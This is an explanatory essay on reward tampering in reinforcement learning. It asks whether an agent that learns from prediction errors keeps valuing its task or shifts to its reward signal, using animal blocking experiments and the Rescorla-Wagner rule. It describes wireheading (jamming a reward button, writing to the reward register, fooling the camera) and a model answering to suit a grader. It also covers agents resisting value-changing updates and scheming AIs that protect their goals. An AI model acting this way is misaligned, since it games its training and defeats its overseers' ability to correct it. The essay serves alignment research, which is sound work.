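# Whether learning from prediction errors keeps an agent's first goals from shifting to its reward signal

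## Reward, value and the reward register

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which is a program or robot that chooses actions. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and a learning rule changes the agent so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. Designers use reinforcement learning for tasks that are easier to score than to program. They decide what earns reward and leave the agent to find the behaviour that earns it.

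The agent may come to want the task. It may also come to want the reward signal, which would give it a reason to pursue the signal directly, by deceiving whoever does the scoring or by changing the number in its own memory. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to expect the agent to want the task rather than the signal if it learns about the task early. His finders-keepers argument, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), is that the first concept to predict a reward well keeps the credit for it. Similarly, an animal that already expects food from one cue learns little about a second cue added later, an effect psychologists call blocking. The argument depends on distinguishing words that ordinary speech treats as interchangeable, especially reward and value.

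### The robot and the button

Suppose an observer watches a cleaning robot through a camera and presses a button whenever the robot drops a piece of rubbish into a bin. The press sends a signal to the robot's computer, where a short program converts the signal to the number 1 and writes it into the reward register, the place in memory that holds the reward until the learning rule reads it. When nobody presses the button, the register holds 0. A robot that cared about a particular event in this chain could try to cause that event without doing any cleaning.

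| Link | What happens | A way to get it without cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rubbish lands in the bin | None, though the robot could empty the bin and fill it again |
| Judgement | The observer decides that rubbish landed in the bin | Hold a photograph of a well-filled bin in front of the camera |
| Press | The observer's finger pushes the button | Push the button with a gripper |
| Register | The number changes from 0 to 1 | Write a 1, or a million, into memory |
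| Update | The learning rule changes the robot | Edit the settings that the rule would have changed |

Everything below the first row is a reward-channel proxy, meaning something on the path that delivers reward and that the robot could value instead of the task. The robot's task concept is its internal representation of the outcome it was meant to bring about, which here is rubbish in the bin.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, formally described this kind of arrangement. The agent observes a reward *R*(*S*; *Θ*), where *S* is the state of the world and *Θ* is the reward function actually running at that moment. The designers intended the reward to be *R*(*S*; *Θ*′), where *Θ*′ is the function they had in mind. The two rewards agree as long as the running function behaves like the intended one and receives accurate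 information about *S*. An agent can make them differ by corrupting that information, as with the photograph in front of the camera, or by changing *Θ*, as when it rewrites the short program to always produce a 1.

While everything works, though, the links occur together. The judgement and the press accompany reward as reliably as the task does, and the number in the register always does, because that number is the reward. The update comes a moment later, but an agent that understood its own training could aim at that too. Ordinary experience therefore does not reveal which link the reward was "about". Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) made this point in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* about an idealised agent that infers its goal from what it observes. If its designers send a large reward to signal that something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude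 that sending the reward was itself what pleased them, and no observation can refute that. Their agent weighs hypotheses about what the reward means, but a robot whose wants build up piece by piece might settle on one link long before it has any notion of the others, so the order in which it learns could matter.

Training does not pick out a single link either. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris drew the causes and effects of training as a graph and asked which motives the process would strengthen. Their answer includes wanting anything that rises and falls with reward. Suppose the robot's computer also copies each reward into a log file, which the learning rule never reads. A robot that cleaned because it wanted high numbers in the log would receive the same reinforcement as one that wanted a clean floor. Their reinforcement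 would differ only if the first robot edited the log directly, because the edit would earn no reward.

Some of these links have already failed in practice. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) cites a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. That behaviour exploits the judgement link, but it is weak evidence about wanting, because the gripper may have had no concept of a judge and simply repeated a movement that scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which a late training checkpoint of a language model was asked for a random odd number. The request came with some apparently stray data describing a grader (the program that scores answers) that rewarded even numbers. The model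 reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. Its belief about the grader steered its answer, but the researchers deliberately defined reward-seeking in a way that leaves open whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Value and prediction error

Value is a learned quantity inside the agent that makes a thought, a state or a plan attractive to it. Reward comes from outside after the event, whereas the robot uses value beforehand to compare plans, such as fetching the crisp packet under the table or staying on its charger. Saying that the robot "wants" something means that its learned values favour plans that lead to it.

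The kind of agent Byrnes has in mind builds a world-model from experience, which is a predictive model of its surroundings and eventually of itself. The agent uses this model to predict a plan's likely consequences, and its learned values determine how attractive those consequences are. It can therefore only want things it has a concept of, so a robot that has never formed the idea of a register cannot plan to fill one. The agent also cannot test imaginary cases on the reward function, so it learns what earns reward only by receiving some.

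Values change through prediction error, the reward received minus the reward predicted. Suppose the robot expects 0.2 from dropping a can into the bin and receives 1. The error is 0.8, and the learning rule raises the value of what led up to it. After enough cans the robot expects 1 and receives 1, the error is 0, and the values stay where they are. If the observer dozes off and no press comes, the error is −1 and the values drop. (In a task this brief, value and predicted reward are nearly the same number. In longer tasks value covers all the reward that the agent expects from a given point onward.)

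A prediction error is a single number that doesn't identify its cause. When the first surprising 1 arrives, the robot's internal state includes the can, the bin, the colour of the wall and perhaps the click of a button. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of these concepts or computations the error will change. Byrnes pictures an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. If the agent puts 10 points of desire on a scenario that then brings a reward of −5, the demon edits the desires to shrink the mismatch. The demon doesn't understand the world or what any of the desires mean, and it uses rules of thumb, such as adjusting whatever the agent happens to be thinking about at the time. Credit can therefore go to the task concept, the click or the wall.

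### Knowing what brings reward, and wanting it

The world-model and the values are stored separately, so learning a fact can change the first without changing the second. If the robot reads its own wiring diagram and learns that the button feeds the register, its world-model will correctly predict that pushing the button would produce a 1. But the discovery involves no reward, so it produces no prediction error of the kind that changes values, and the thought of pushing the button may remain as neutral as before. Byrnes relies on this separation in *Reward button alignment* (2025), a later piece on how one might deliberately build an AI that wants a button pressed. He writes that telling the AI that the button exists would not be enough; it would need a few actual "hits", just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them.

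The size of the gap between knowing about reward and wanting it depends on how the agent scores its plans. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that optimises the reward it observes. If this agent can cause an event that raises its observed reward, it has an instrumental goal (a goal held as a means) to cause that event, so knowing how to raise the reward is enough to make it want to. Their analysis shows what such an agent has reason to do, but not that training produces one.

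Readers of Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022) argued over the same gap in the comments. One held that an agent which judges plans by its current values will reject tampering, since smashing the camera leaves the rubbish on the floor. Another replied that this depends entirely on what those values are. If designers had started the value function from the weights of the language model GPT-3, he would bet on it giving a high score to a plan such as typing a command and then feeling amazingly good, even if the agent had never tried it. He thought an agent trained to predict its rewards directly would be even more tempted, if its model correctly predicted the reward from tampering. This is a good reply, because values learned from some experiences spread to similar thoughts, and a thought about reward may resemble things the agent already likes. So judging plans by current values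 keeps the robot from being tempted only if those values don't already favour tampering.

### Wireheading

The word *wireheading* comes from experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats grew so attached to the button that they forgot to eat and sleep. Writers on AI have since used the word for several different things. Gao uses it only for tampering directly with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as by setting the reward register, and has other names for fooling the inputs of the reward function and for changing the function itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* applies it to any manipulation of the measurement process. The broader sense suits the robot better, because the press and the register raise the same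 worry about what it values. Wireheading here therefore means acting to obtain the reward signal itself by interfering with the process that produces it. A robot that empties the bin and fills it again is not wireheading, because it exploits a badly chosen rule without interfering with the measurement.

An agent can interfere with its reward button even if it doesn't value reward. Byrnes points out that an agent with desires has a motive to sabotage whatever edits them, since it would stop pursuing what it now cares about if they changed. For example, a robot that wants clean floors might disable the button so that nobody could train that desire out of it.

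Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward, other things equal, from a strong one, where it cares about nothing else. He thinks almost all humans have only the weak drive. This rests on the rough assumption, which he has doubts about, that wanting reward amounts to wanting to feel good. People like to feel good but care about other things too. His account of credit assignment leads to the same expectation for machines. Sometimes the agent will be thinking about the reward signal when a surprise arrives, and the signal will gain some value. At other times it will be thinking about something else, such as food, friendship or, in the robot's case, the bin, and that will gain value instead. The agent would have a strong drive only if nothing except reward still had value.

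A drive can be weak, in that the robot also has other desires, and still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the robot's values add up, with 10 for each piece of rubbish in the bin and 1 for each press of the button. It will bin a piece of rubbish rather than press the button once, but if it can jam the button so that it fires a thousand times an hour, it will do that instead. Byrnes hopes that a cautious design could keep a weak drive from leading to catastrophe, because the other desires still count against it, but whether they outweigh it depends on how much value each option offers.

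### What a conditioning experiment measures

The argument that the task will remain the agent's goal relies on evidence from conditioning experiments in animals. In these experiments, a researcher presents a cue, such as a tone or a light, and follows it with a biologically important outcome, such as food or a mild shock. This outcome plays the part of reward. After some pairings, the animal begins to respond to the cue alone. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food, and a rat will freeze at a tone that has come before shocks. The researcher measures the response, in drops of saliva or seconds of freezing, and infers from it how much the animal has learned about the cue.

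For the robot, the cue corresponds to a concept such as "rubbish in the bin" or "the button going down", the outcome to the number in the register, and the response to the value that the concept has gained. The response is the weakest match, because a rat that freezes shows that it expects a shock, not that it prefers one plan to another. Other experiments are a closer match, because in them animals learn to work for a signal that has regularly accompanied food. This suggests that a cue can gain some of the value of what it predicts, and a button might too.

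### The question

In 2021 Byrnes wrote that a robot with a remote-control reward button might or might not want to grab the remote. In 2025 he expected a reward button to produce an AI that wants the button pressed. But the later case starts differently. The AI sees the press just before each reward arrives, and the designers keep competing motives small or remove them beforehand, if necessary by resetting the learned values to zero, so no established motive competes with wanting the press.

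The harder case is a robot that has already learned to value rubbish in the bin and predicts its reward accurately from that concept alone. It later discovers the observer's judgement, the button and the register, while cleaning continues to bring the same reward as before. Will learning from prediction errors now give the button press or the number in the register any value of its own? If so, will that value be high enough for the robot to choose the press or the number over a clean floor when it cannot have both?

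## The argument that the first good predictor keeps the credit

Byrnes used candy to illustrate why he thought the register would gain little value. Children learn early that eating candy brings a reward, and the idea of eating candy becomes attractive to them. Years later they may learn that particular signals in the brain go along with the same reward. The thought of those signals then predicts the reward just as well as the thought of candy does, but learning about the signals does not by itself make anyone crave them.

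In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes explained this using the little demon, which edits an agent's desires only when a reward differs from the prediction. An adult who eats candy while thinking about neurons gets the reward she expected from the candy, so the demon doesn't edit her desires. No error is left that could strengthen a rival desire for the brain signals. For the cleaning robot, rubbish in the bin corresponds to the candy and the number in the register to the brain signals.

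Byrnes repeated the argument in a later series of posts, last revised in July 2024, about AI that learns the way he thinks the human brain does. In that version, the brain contains many small predictors, such as one for sweet tastes and another for pain. Once a concept allows one predictor to predict well, learning stops in that predictor but can continue in the others, so someone who already knows that candy tastes sweet can still learn that it causes toothache.

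### Blocking and "explaining away"

Byrnes related his argument to blocking in animals and to "explaining away" in Bayes nets, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In a simple example, a lawn gets wet if it rains or if the sprinkler runs, and each happens independently on one day in five. When the lawn is wet, the probability that it rained rises from 20% to about 56%. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Similarly, candy already accounts for the reward, which leaves less for the brain signals to explain.

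This comparison leaves out the effect of order. Someone who hears about the sprinkler before seeing the wet lawn arrives at the same 20%, whereas the robot's values depend on which concept it learned first. An ideal reasoner who discovered the button late would go back over its old rewards and check whether the presses explained them as well as the rubbish did. The demon can't do this because it has no record of past rewards, only the current desires, which it adjusts when the next error arrives. If designers reset the robot's values to zero and retrained them on a full record of its experience, including every press, the task would lose the advantage of having been learned first.

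### Why a weak drive is still likely

Finders-keepers is one of three considerations that Byrnes lists when he asks whether an agent will come to want its reward signal. Another is that credit may go mainly to whatever comes slightly before a surprise, which would make the reward signal a poor candidate for credit. The third is that a learning system may have built-in biases about which concepts get credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they do not easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes thinks that the brain's predictor of nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds.

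He tentatively proposes a bias towards simple patterns in what the agent senses and against abstract ideas. This would make the register an unlikely goal, because the robot never sees it. But the bias might also favour a bright red button over a clean floor, so it would not always protect the task.

Byrnes expects designers to avoid a strong wireheading drive easily, because credit only has to make one thing besides reward attractive. He thinks a weak drive is much harder to avoid, since some surprises will come while the agent is thinking about reward. Timing and biases might keep the drive small, but he thinks removing it would take special techniques, such as finding the reward signal in the agent's world-model and locking its value at neutral. These techniques would be unnecessary if the first good predictor always kept all the credit. Finders-keepers should therefore limit how much value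 the reward signal gains without keeping that value at zero.

### The argument in steps

Applied to the robot, the argument has five premises, each of which evidence could refute.

1. The robot's values change only through prediction error. Byrnes's own account contains an exception. His agent learns a reward model, which predicts the reward at a given step, alongside values that cover the longer run. When it imagines a plan, it can notice that the two disagree and adjust one to match the other. If the robot's reward model correctly predicted a huge number from writing to the register, the robot might raise the value of doing so without ever having tried it. An experiment could look for values that change while the robot is only thinking.

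2. The task concept gained value before the robot had any idea of the register. Early tests of what the robot chooses could show otherwise, as could evidence that it started training with ideas about reward. Language models usually start reinforcement learning after reading a great deal of text, some of which discusses rewards and graders.

3. The task concept predicts the reward almost perfectly. Small random errors need not matter, since they raise values about as often as they lower them. The premise fails if the errors follow a pattern that the robot could predict by thinking about the observer, for example if he presses the button only when the rubbish faces the camera.

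4. The register and the events leading to it are redundant cues, so knowing about them brings the robot no extra reward. The robot would refute this if it learned to hold each piece of rubbish up to the camera so that the observer never missed one. Its rewards would then exceed its predictions while it had the observer in mind.

5. The robot has never obtained reward by tampering. A log showing that its gripper once knocked the button would refute this, because the accident would have brought an unexpected reward at the moment when the button was moving.

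Therefore, the register gains little value. But it could already have had value, so the argument also assumes that the thought of the register was not attractive to begin with.

Designers who rely on the robot's inexperience with tampering need learning to go far enough to make cleaning attractive but stop before it makes tampering attractive. Byrnes points out that an agent whose values perfectly matched the reward function would wirehead, because tampering does produce reward. But if its values never moved towards the reward function, it would not learn to want the task.

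Byrnes has also defended a similar conclusion without relying on the order in which the agent learns things. In a later forum discussion, he argued that an agent could want someone to press a button without wanting to short-circuit the wire behind it. A reader asked whether this depended on which of the two the agent had learned about first. Byrnes replied that he had been assuming an agent that already understood such buttons. He expected it to want conspicuous things in the world that come just before reward. This argument relies on timing and salience, so it could hold even if the robot knew about the register from the start.

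### Turner's argument from reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimisers, which he defined as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In one of his examples, a person eats pizza with friends, and the taste brings a reward that strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby or taking out a wallet. If the person was not thinking about reward, no thought about reward is strengthened. But someone who ate because "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would become a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward.

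Turner suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater" to remove the word's pleasant associations. A robot whose thoughts about rubbish have preceded every past update may work out that pressing the button would cause another one, but Turner asks why it would want to. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its history has made it value updates for their own sake.

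Byrnes's argument depends on whether the reward was a surprise, while Turner's depends on what the agent was thinking. If a robot cleans in order to fill the register and receives exactly the rewards it expects, then on Byrnes's account the thought of the register gets no stronger, but on Turner's account every reward could strengthen it.

How much this difference matters depends on the algorithm. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust an agent's choice of actions directly instead of teaching it to plan with a world-model. The simplest form of REINFORCE makes an action more likely after any positive reward, expected or not. PPO normally uses the advantage, which is how much better an action scored than expected, so a fully expected reward has little effect.

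In November 2022, Turner had already corrected his essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He decided that this was not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations. The correction weakens the argument somewhat, because an update that makes cleaning more likely need not strengthen the thought that led to it. The update could strengthen any part of the network that favours cleaning, perhaps including one that represents the observer.

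Turner also considered whether a young agent might think about reward from the start. He answered that an agent working in a blue room might just as well put rubbish away to make the wall blue, and asked why anyone would consider either possibility. The two cases differ, though, because the agent will still receive rewards if it moves to a green room, but it will never receive one without a number in the register.

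He had a better answer to the claim that training selects for agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching the goal and for approaching red things just as strongly as it does for getting reward. Evolution likewise selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things.

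Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the behaviour that earns the most reward. In value iteration, for example, a large reward raises the value of the states next to it, then the states next to those, until the agent heads for the reward from any state. Turner replied that the conditions of these theorems don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. His argument, like Byrnes's, depends on the agent not having tried tampering. He also expects intelligent agents to develop some weaker, secondary desires for reward.

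Byrnes commented that he would have limited the claim to a class of model-based agents that includes people, and said only that such an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. He thought that an agent whose first few rewards all follow completed tasks might come to want to complete the task, get the reward or both, and that it was hard to predict which. Paul Christiano and Lukas Finnveden, two other AI safety researchers, objected in the same comments that reward and task completion rarely match closely enough for the agent to end up pursuing the task rather than the reward.

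Turner came closer to finders-keepers in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), where he imagined training an AI to acquire diamonds. The AI already has a concept of a diamond from earlier training, and it receives reward for approaching one. Early updates teach it something like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it". Its tasks then get harder, progressing to solving mazes and winning simulated chess games, but they all end near a diamond, so each reward strengthens the same habit. By the time the AI forms more sophisticated concepts, the diamond concept already leads to behavior that gets the reward. Turner calls this gradient starvation. Training changes a neural network along a gradient, the direction that most quickly improves its score, and when one concept already produces high-scoring behavior, little gradient is left to strengthen another.

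Turner also suggested, in forum comments, that gradient starvation could affect an AI's thoughts about training. If an AI valued diamonds before it learned how its training worked, he wrote, updates towards caring about the training process might shrink to almost nothing. He did not consider this a conclusive rebuttal, and another researcher doubted that the order of learning matters much in large networks.

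In Turner's own diamond story, however, the AI develops a drive for a high number in its reward register, though this is much weaker than its desire for diamonds. He thinks one training exercise might contribute. The AI chooses between two diamonds for certain, which bring negative reward, and an even chance of five, which brings positive reward. The exercise is meant to make the AI want as many diamonds as possible, but it also means having diamonds no longer guarantees reward.

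### Keeping a goal without meaning to

An agent might also keep its goal on purpose. The AI in the diamond story eventually understands its training well enough to predict that some updates would make it care less about diamonds. It would then acquire fewer diamonds, so it plans its actions to avoid those updates. It might also install tripwires that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values change. To do this, the AI needs to understand its training, foresee how updates would change its values, and have some control over those changes.

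Blocking requires no foresight or intention. A rat that learns little about an added cue isn't trying to protect what it already knows, and a robot could keep its first goal in the same way without knowing that anyone was training it. An agent can even lack experience with tampering by accident. In the comments on Turner's essay, Byrnes discussed an agent that understands its situation and deliberately avoids experiences that would change what it wants. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, added that an agent might settle on a goal other than reward without deliberately avoiding anything, because it had not tried everything.

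In Turner's story, gradient starvation preserves the desire for diamonds until the AI is clever enough to protect it. But an agent that deliberately guards its goals will protect whatever it wants at the time. If the robot already valued button presses when it learned to guard its goals, it would guard that desire too.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined a more deceptive strategy in *Scheming AIs* (2023). An AI that wants something to happen after training might seek high reward during training so that training doesn't change its real goal. Under what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, the goal would then stop changing. The AI would already be pursuing reward as a means to its goal, so training could improve only its skills.

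Carlsmith doubts this, and gives the example of an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make behaviour more likely to recur when the stacking goes better than expected, and less likely when it goes worse. If the crystallization hypothesis were right, the altruist would return with superb technique and unchanged values. Carlsmith thinks the altruist might well come to love good brick-stacking and feel revulsion at bricks stacked wrongly, because motives and skills are hard to separate.

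The example also shows a limit on finders-keepers, because the machine responds to prediction errors, as Byrnes's demon does. While the robot is still getting better at cleaning, its rewards will often exceed its predictions. If it has already discovered the register, each surprise could give the register some value. Finders-keepers protects best once the robot's performance has levelled off.

Finders-keepers and crystallization both require that learning has nothing left to correct, but they preserve different kinds of goal. Finders-keepers preserves a goal that predicts the reward. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pointed out to Carlsmith that a scheming AI's goal could drift, because it need not resemble what earns reward. An AI that earns reward so that it can later make paperclips would do equally well in training if it came to want staples instead. The robot's desire to clean is less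 likely to drift. If the robot came to value rubbish in the bin less, it would predict too little reward, and the resulting errors would push the value back up.

But those errors may also raise the value of the register. Carlsmith mentions regularisation as one cause of drift, and common forms of it steadily shrink the numbers that a neural network has learned. Suppose the robot predicts its reward by adding the value of the task, which starts at 1, to the value of the register, which starts at 0. Every night both values shrink by a tenth. The next day they add up to 0.9 but the reward is 1, so the error is 0.1. If the robot has both concepts in mind, the learning rule might divide this equally between them, giving the task a value of 0.95 and the register 0.05. Each day the total returns to 1, but the gap between the two values shrinks by a tenth. After twenty days the task has a value of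 about 0.56 and the register about 0.44, even though the robot has never tampered with anything.

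## Blocking, overshadowing and the error-correction rule

Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University in Ontario, discovered blocking in the 1960s while studying attention in rats. Rats that already feared one signal learned almost nothing about a second signal added later, even though they noticed it. Kamin had suspected that they would not notice the second signal because the first would hold their attention.

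### Kamin's rats

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, first trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, and after ten hours they pressed at a steady rate. He then turned on a three-minute signal four times in each daily session, ending it each time with a half-second electric shock. The signal was a noise, a light in the otherwise dark box, or both.

A frightened rat stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. This suppression ratio is 0.50 if the signal makes no difference and 0 if the rat stops pressing altogether. In the main experiment, every signal ended in a shock until the final test, when Kamin turned on the light alone.

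| Group | First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Control | None | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Reverse order | Noise and light, 8 trials | Noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |
| Noise only | Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |

The control group almost stopped pressing when the light came on. The blocking group had received the same eight pairings of light and shock, yet it behaved like the rats that had never seen the light. (A new light slightly reduces pressing, which is why neither group scored 0.50.) The reverse-order group had the same trials as the blocking group in a different order, and it feared the light more, even though it had last seen the light four days earlier. When Kamin swapped the noise and the light, the rats again learned nothing measurable about the added cue.

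Many psychologists had assumed that an animal would connect two events if they occurred together often enough. *Classical Conditioning* (Eelen, 2018), an essay first published in Dutch in 1980, describes other results that count against this assumption. When Robert Rescorla made shocks just as likely without a signal as with one, the signal acquired no special meaning for the animals, although it had coincided with some of the shocks. In another experiment, three groups received the same pairings of a two-part signal with shock, but how much they learned about one part depended on whether the other part also appeared alone and what followed it. How much an animal learns about a cue therefore depends on how much the cue adds to what the animal can already predict.

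Kamin gave up his idea about attention because the rats reacted the first time the light joined the noise. Across 153 animals, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so the light had disturbed them before they could know whether it mattered. He concluded that the shock had to surprise the animal. Only then would it prompt "mental work", perhaps a search back through recent events, and the animal would connect the shock to what it found.

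Kamin reported variations on the procedure in another talk that spring, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*. With four noise trials at the start instead of sixteen, the ratio for the light was 0.26, about midway between full learning and none. With 24 trials of noise and light together instead of eight, it was still 0.45, so the extra trials did not overcome the block. But when he sounded the noise without shock until the rats no longer feared it, and only then added the light, they learned about the light almost normally. This suggests that the first cue blocks learning about an added cue only if it still predicts the outcome when the new cue is introduced.

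The established predictor also has to be present at the right moment. Kamin took rats that already feared a noise and trained them with a three-minute light that ended in a shock. They learned about the light more slowly if the noise sounded during the last five seconds before the shock, but at the normal rate if it sounded during the first five seconds of the light. By analogy, the cleaning robot's task concept would protect it only if that concept was active when the reward arrived.

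### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into an equation. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, concluded that few models in experimental psychology had been as influential. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- *V* is the cue's associative strength, meaning how strongly it leads the animal to expect the outcome. It normally starts at 0, and ΔV is the change in it.
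- *α* is the cue's salience, between 0 and 1. A bright light has a higher α than a dim one.
- *β* is a learning rate that depends on the outcome.
- *λ* is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. It is 0 if the outcome does not occur.
- *ΣV* is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present.

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Navarro points out in *RW1972* that the cues share one global error and that each cue's α never changes. Because the error is shared, a cue can stop gaining strength when another cue predicts the outcome, no matter how often the first cue has appeared with that outcome.

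Suppose that αβ is 0.2 for both cues and that λ is 1. On the first trial with the first cue alone, the error is 1, so the cue's strength rises to 0.2. The next error is 0.8, which adds 0.16. After ten trials the strength is 0.89 and the error is 0.11. A second, equally salient cue then joins the first. The two cues share the same error, so they split the remaining 0.11 equally, and the second cue's strength ends near 0.05. In a control group that had no trials with the first cue alone, the two cues split the full 1 equally and end at 0.5 each.

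| Trials with the first cue alone | Strength of the first cue | Error left | Final strength of the added cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Three trials are too few to produce much blocking. The added cue ends with about half the strength it has in the control group.

The general result follows from the same steps. Set β to 1, so that α is the whole learning rate. Each trial with the first cue alone leaves a fraction 1 − α of the error, so after *n* trials the error is (1 − α)ⁿ. The added cue then receives half of this, whereas the control cue receives half of 1. The fraction of learning that blocking prevents is therefore

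1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

which is exactly the strength of the first cue when the second one joins it. Blocking is complete only in proportion to what the animal has already learned. If the added cue is more or less salient than the first, it takes a different share of the error, but it takes the same share in the control group, so the fraction stays the same. (All this assumes that training with both cues continues until no error is left.)

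With four trials and a rate of 0.2, the formula predicts 59% blocking. Kamin's rats had a suppression ratio of 0.26 after four noise trials, which is 54% of the way from the control group's 0.05 to the 0.44 of rats that had learned nothing about the light. The close match is partly luck, since 0.2 is a convenient number and a suppression ratio need not change in proportion to *V*. But the rule correctly predicts that a few earlier noise trials partly block learning about the light.

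The formula shows that the robot's case depends heavily on the third premise of the finders-keepers argument, that the task concept already predicts the reward almost perfectly. If the robot discovers the register when the task concept predicts only half of the reward, the register can gain some of the credit for the other half.

One of Kamin's results is harder to fit to the rule. He alternated trials of noise and light together, which ended in shock, with trials of noise alone, which didn't. Rats that started with this training soon learned the difference, and their ratio for the light alone was 0.13. Other rats first had 16 trials in which the noise alone ended in shock. During 16 alternating trials afterwards, they showed no sign of telling the two kinds of trial apart, and they didn't fear the light, although only the light distinguished the trials that ended in shock.

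According to the rule, each noise without a shock should weaken the noise's association with shock, leaving a prediction error from which the light can gain strength. At the rate used above, the light's strength would reach about 0.41 after eight trials of each kind. A smaller β for trials without shock would lower that figure, and Kamin's rats were slow to lose their fear of the noise. They might have learned about the light eventually, but the experiment suggests that an animal can keep relying on its first cue for some time after a better one appears. A robot might likewise keep crediting the task for a while after the observer's button press becomes the better predictor.

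### When neither cue has a head start

Pavlov noticed that when he trained a dog with a strong and a weak signal together, the weak one often had no effect on its own, which is called overshadowing. Kamin wondered whether some of Pavlov's dogs had met the strong signal in earlier experiments, so he tested rats with no such history. He gave them eight trials with the light and a quiet 50-decibel noise together. Their ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise, although other rats readily learned to fear the same noise when it came alone. With an 80-decibel noise and 16 trials, the rats learned about both cues, and the ratios were 0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise.

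The rule produces overshadowing without further assumptions. If two cues have saliences of 0.4 and 0.1, and β and λ are both 1, the first trial raises their strengths to 0.4 and 0.1. This halves the error, so the second trial adds 0.2 and 0.05. The strong cue always gains four times as much as the weak one, and they end at 0.8 and 0.2. The weak cue would have reached 1 on its own. Even the control group in a blocking experiment shows overshadowing, because each cue gets only half the strength it could have had.

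Kamin instead explained overshadowing as a form of blocking, in which the rats learned about the strong cue first and it then blocked the weak one. As evidence, he showed that overshadowing disappeared with a much stronger shock, which made the rats learn quickly about either cue. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, by contrast, both cues gain strength together from the first trial. The rule might still accommodate Kamin's result, since a stronger shock raises λ, and even a fifth of a large λ could be enough to stop a rat from pressing.

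A more salient cue can also overtake one that was learned first. Suppose the task concept has a salience of 0.1 and a bright red button has 0.4. If the robot learns about the task alone for ten trials, the task reaches 0.65. The two then share the remaining 0.35, with the task ending at 0.72 and the button at 0.28. If the robot learns about the task alone for only three trials, the task reaches 0.27. The button then gains most of the remainder and ends at 0.58, ahead of the task at 0.42. Kamin found partial blocking of this kind when he trained rats with the quiet noise first and then added the light. Their suppression ratio for the light was 0.21, compared with 0.06 in rats that had begun with both.

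### Gradient descent, and rewards further ahead

The rule also has a simple mathematical justification. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, derives it by treating the animal as a linear predictor, which adds up a weight for each cue present. Let *x* be 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, let *w* be its weight, and let *r* be the reward. The prediction is r̂ = Σwx, and a natural measure of how bad it is is half the squared error:

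L = ½(r − r̂)²

The slope of L with respect to one cue's weight is −x(r − r̂). Gradient descent changes each weight by a small step against its slope, so with a step size η the change is

Δw = ηx(r − r̂)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with *w* for *V*, *r* for λ and η for αβ. Cues with different saliences have different step sizes. An absent cue has x = 0, so its weight doesn't change.

This way of writing the rule shows why the order of learning matters. When two cues always appear together and the reward is 1, any pair of weights that add up to 1 makes the error zero. The weights 0.95 and 0.05 predict the reward as well as 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1. Gradient descent stops at the first such pair it reaches, which depends on the starting weights and the step sizes. Once the predictions are right, the rule doesn't favor any particular split of value between the task and the register, so the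 nightly shrinkage described earlier could move value from one to the other.

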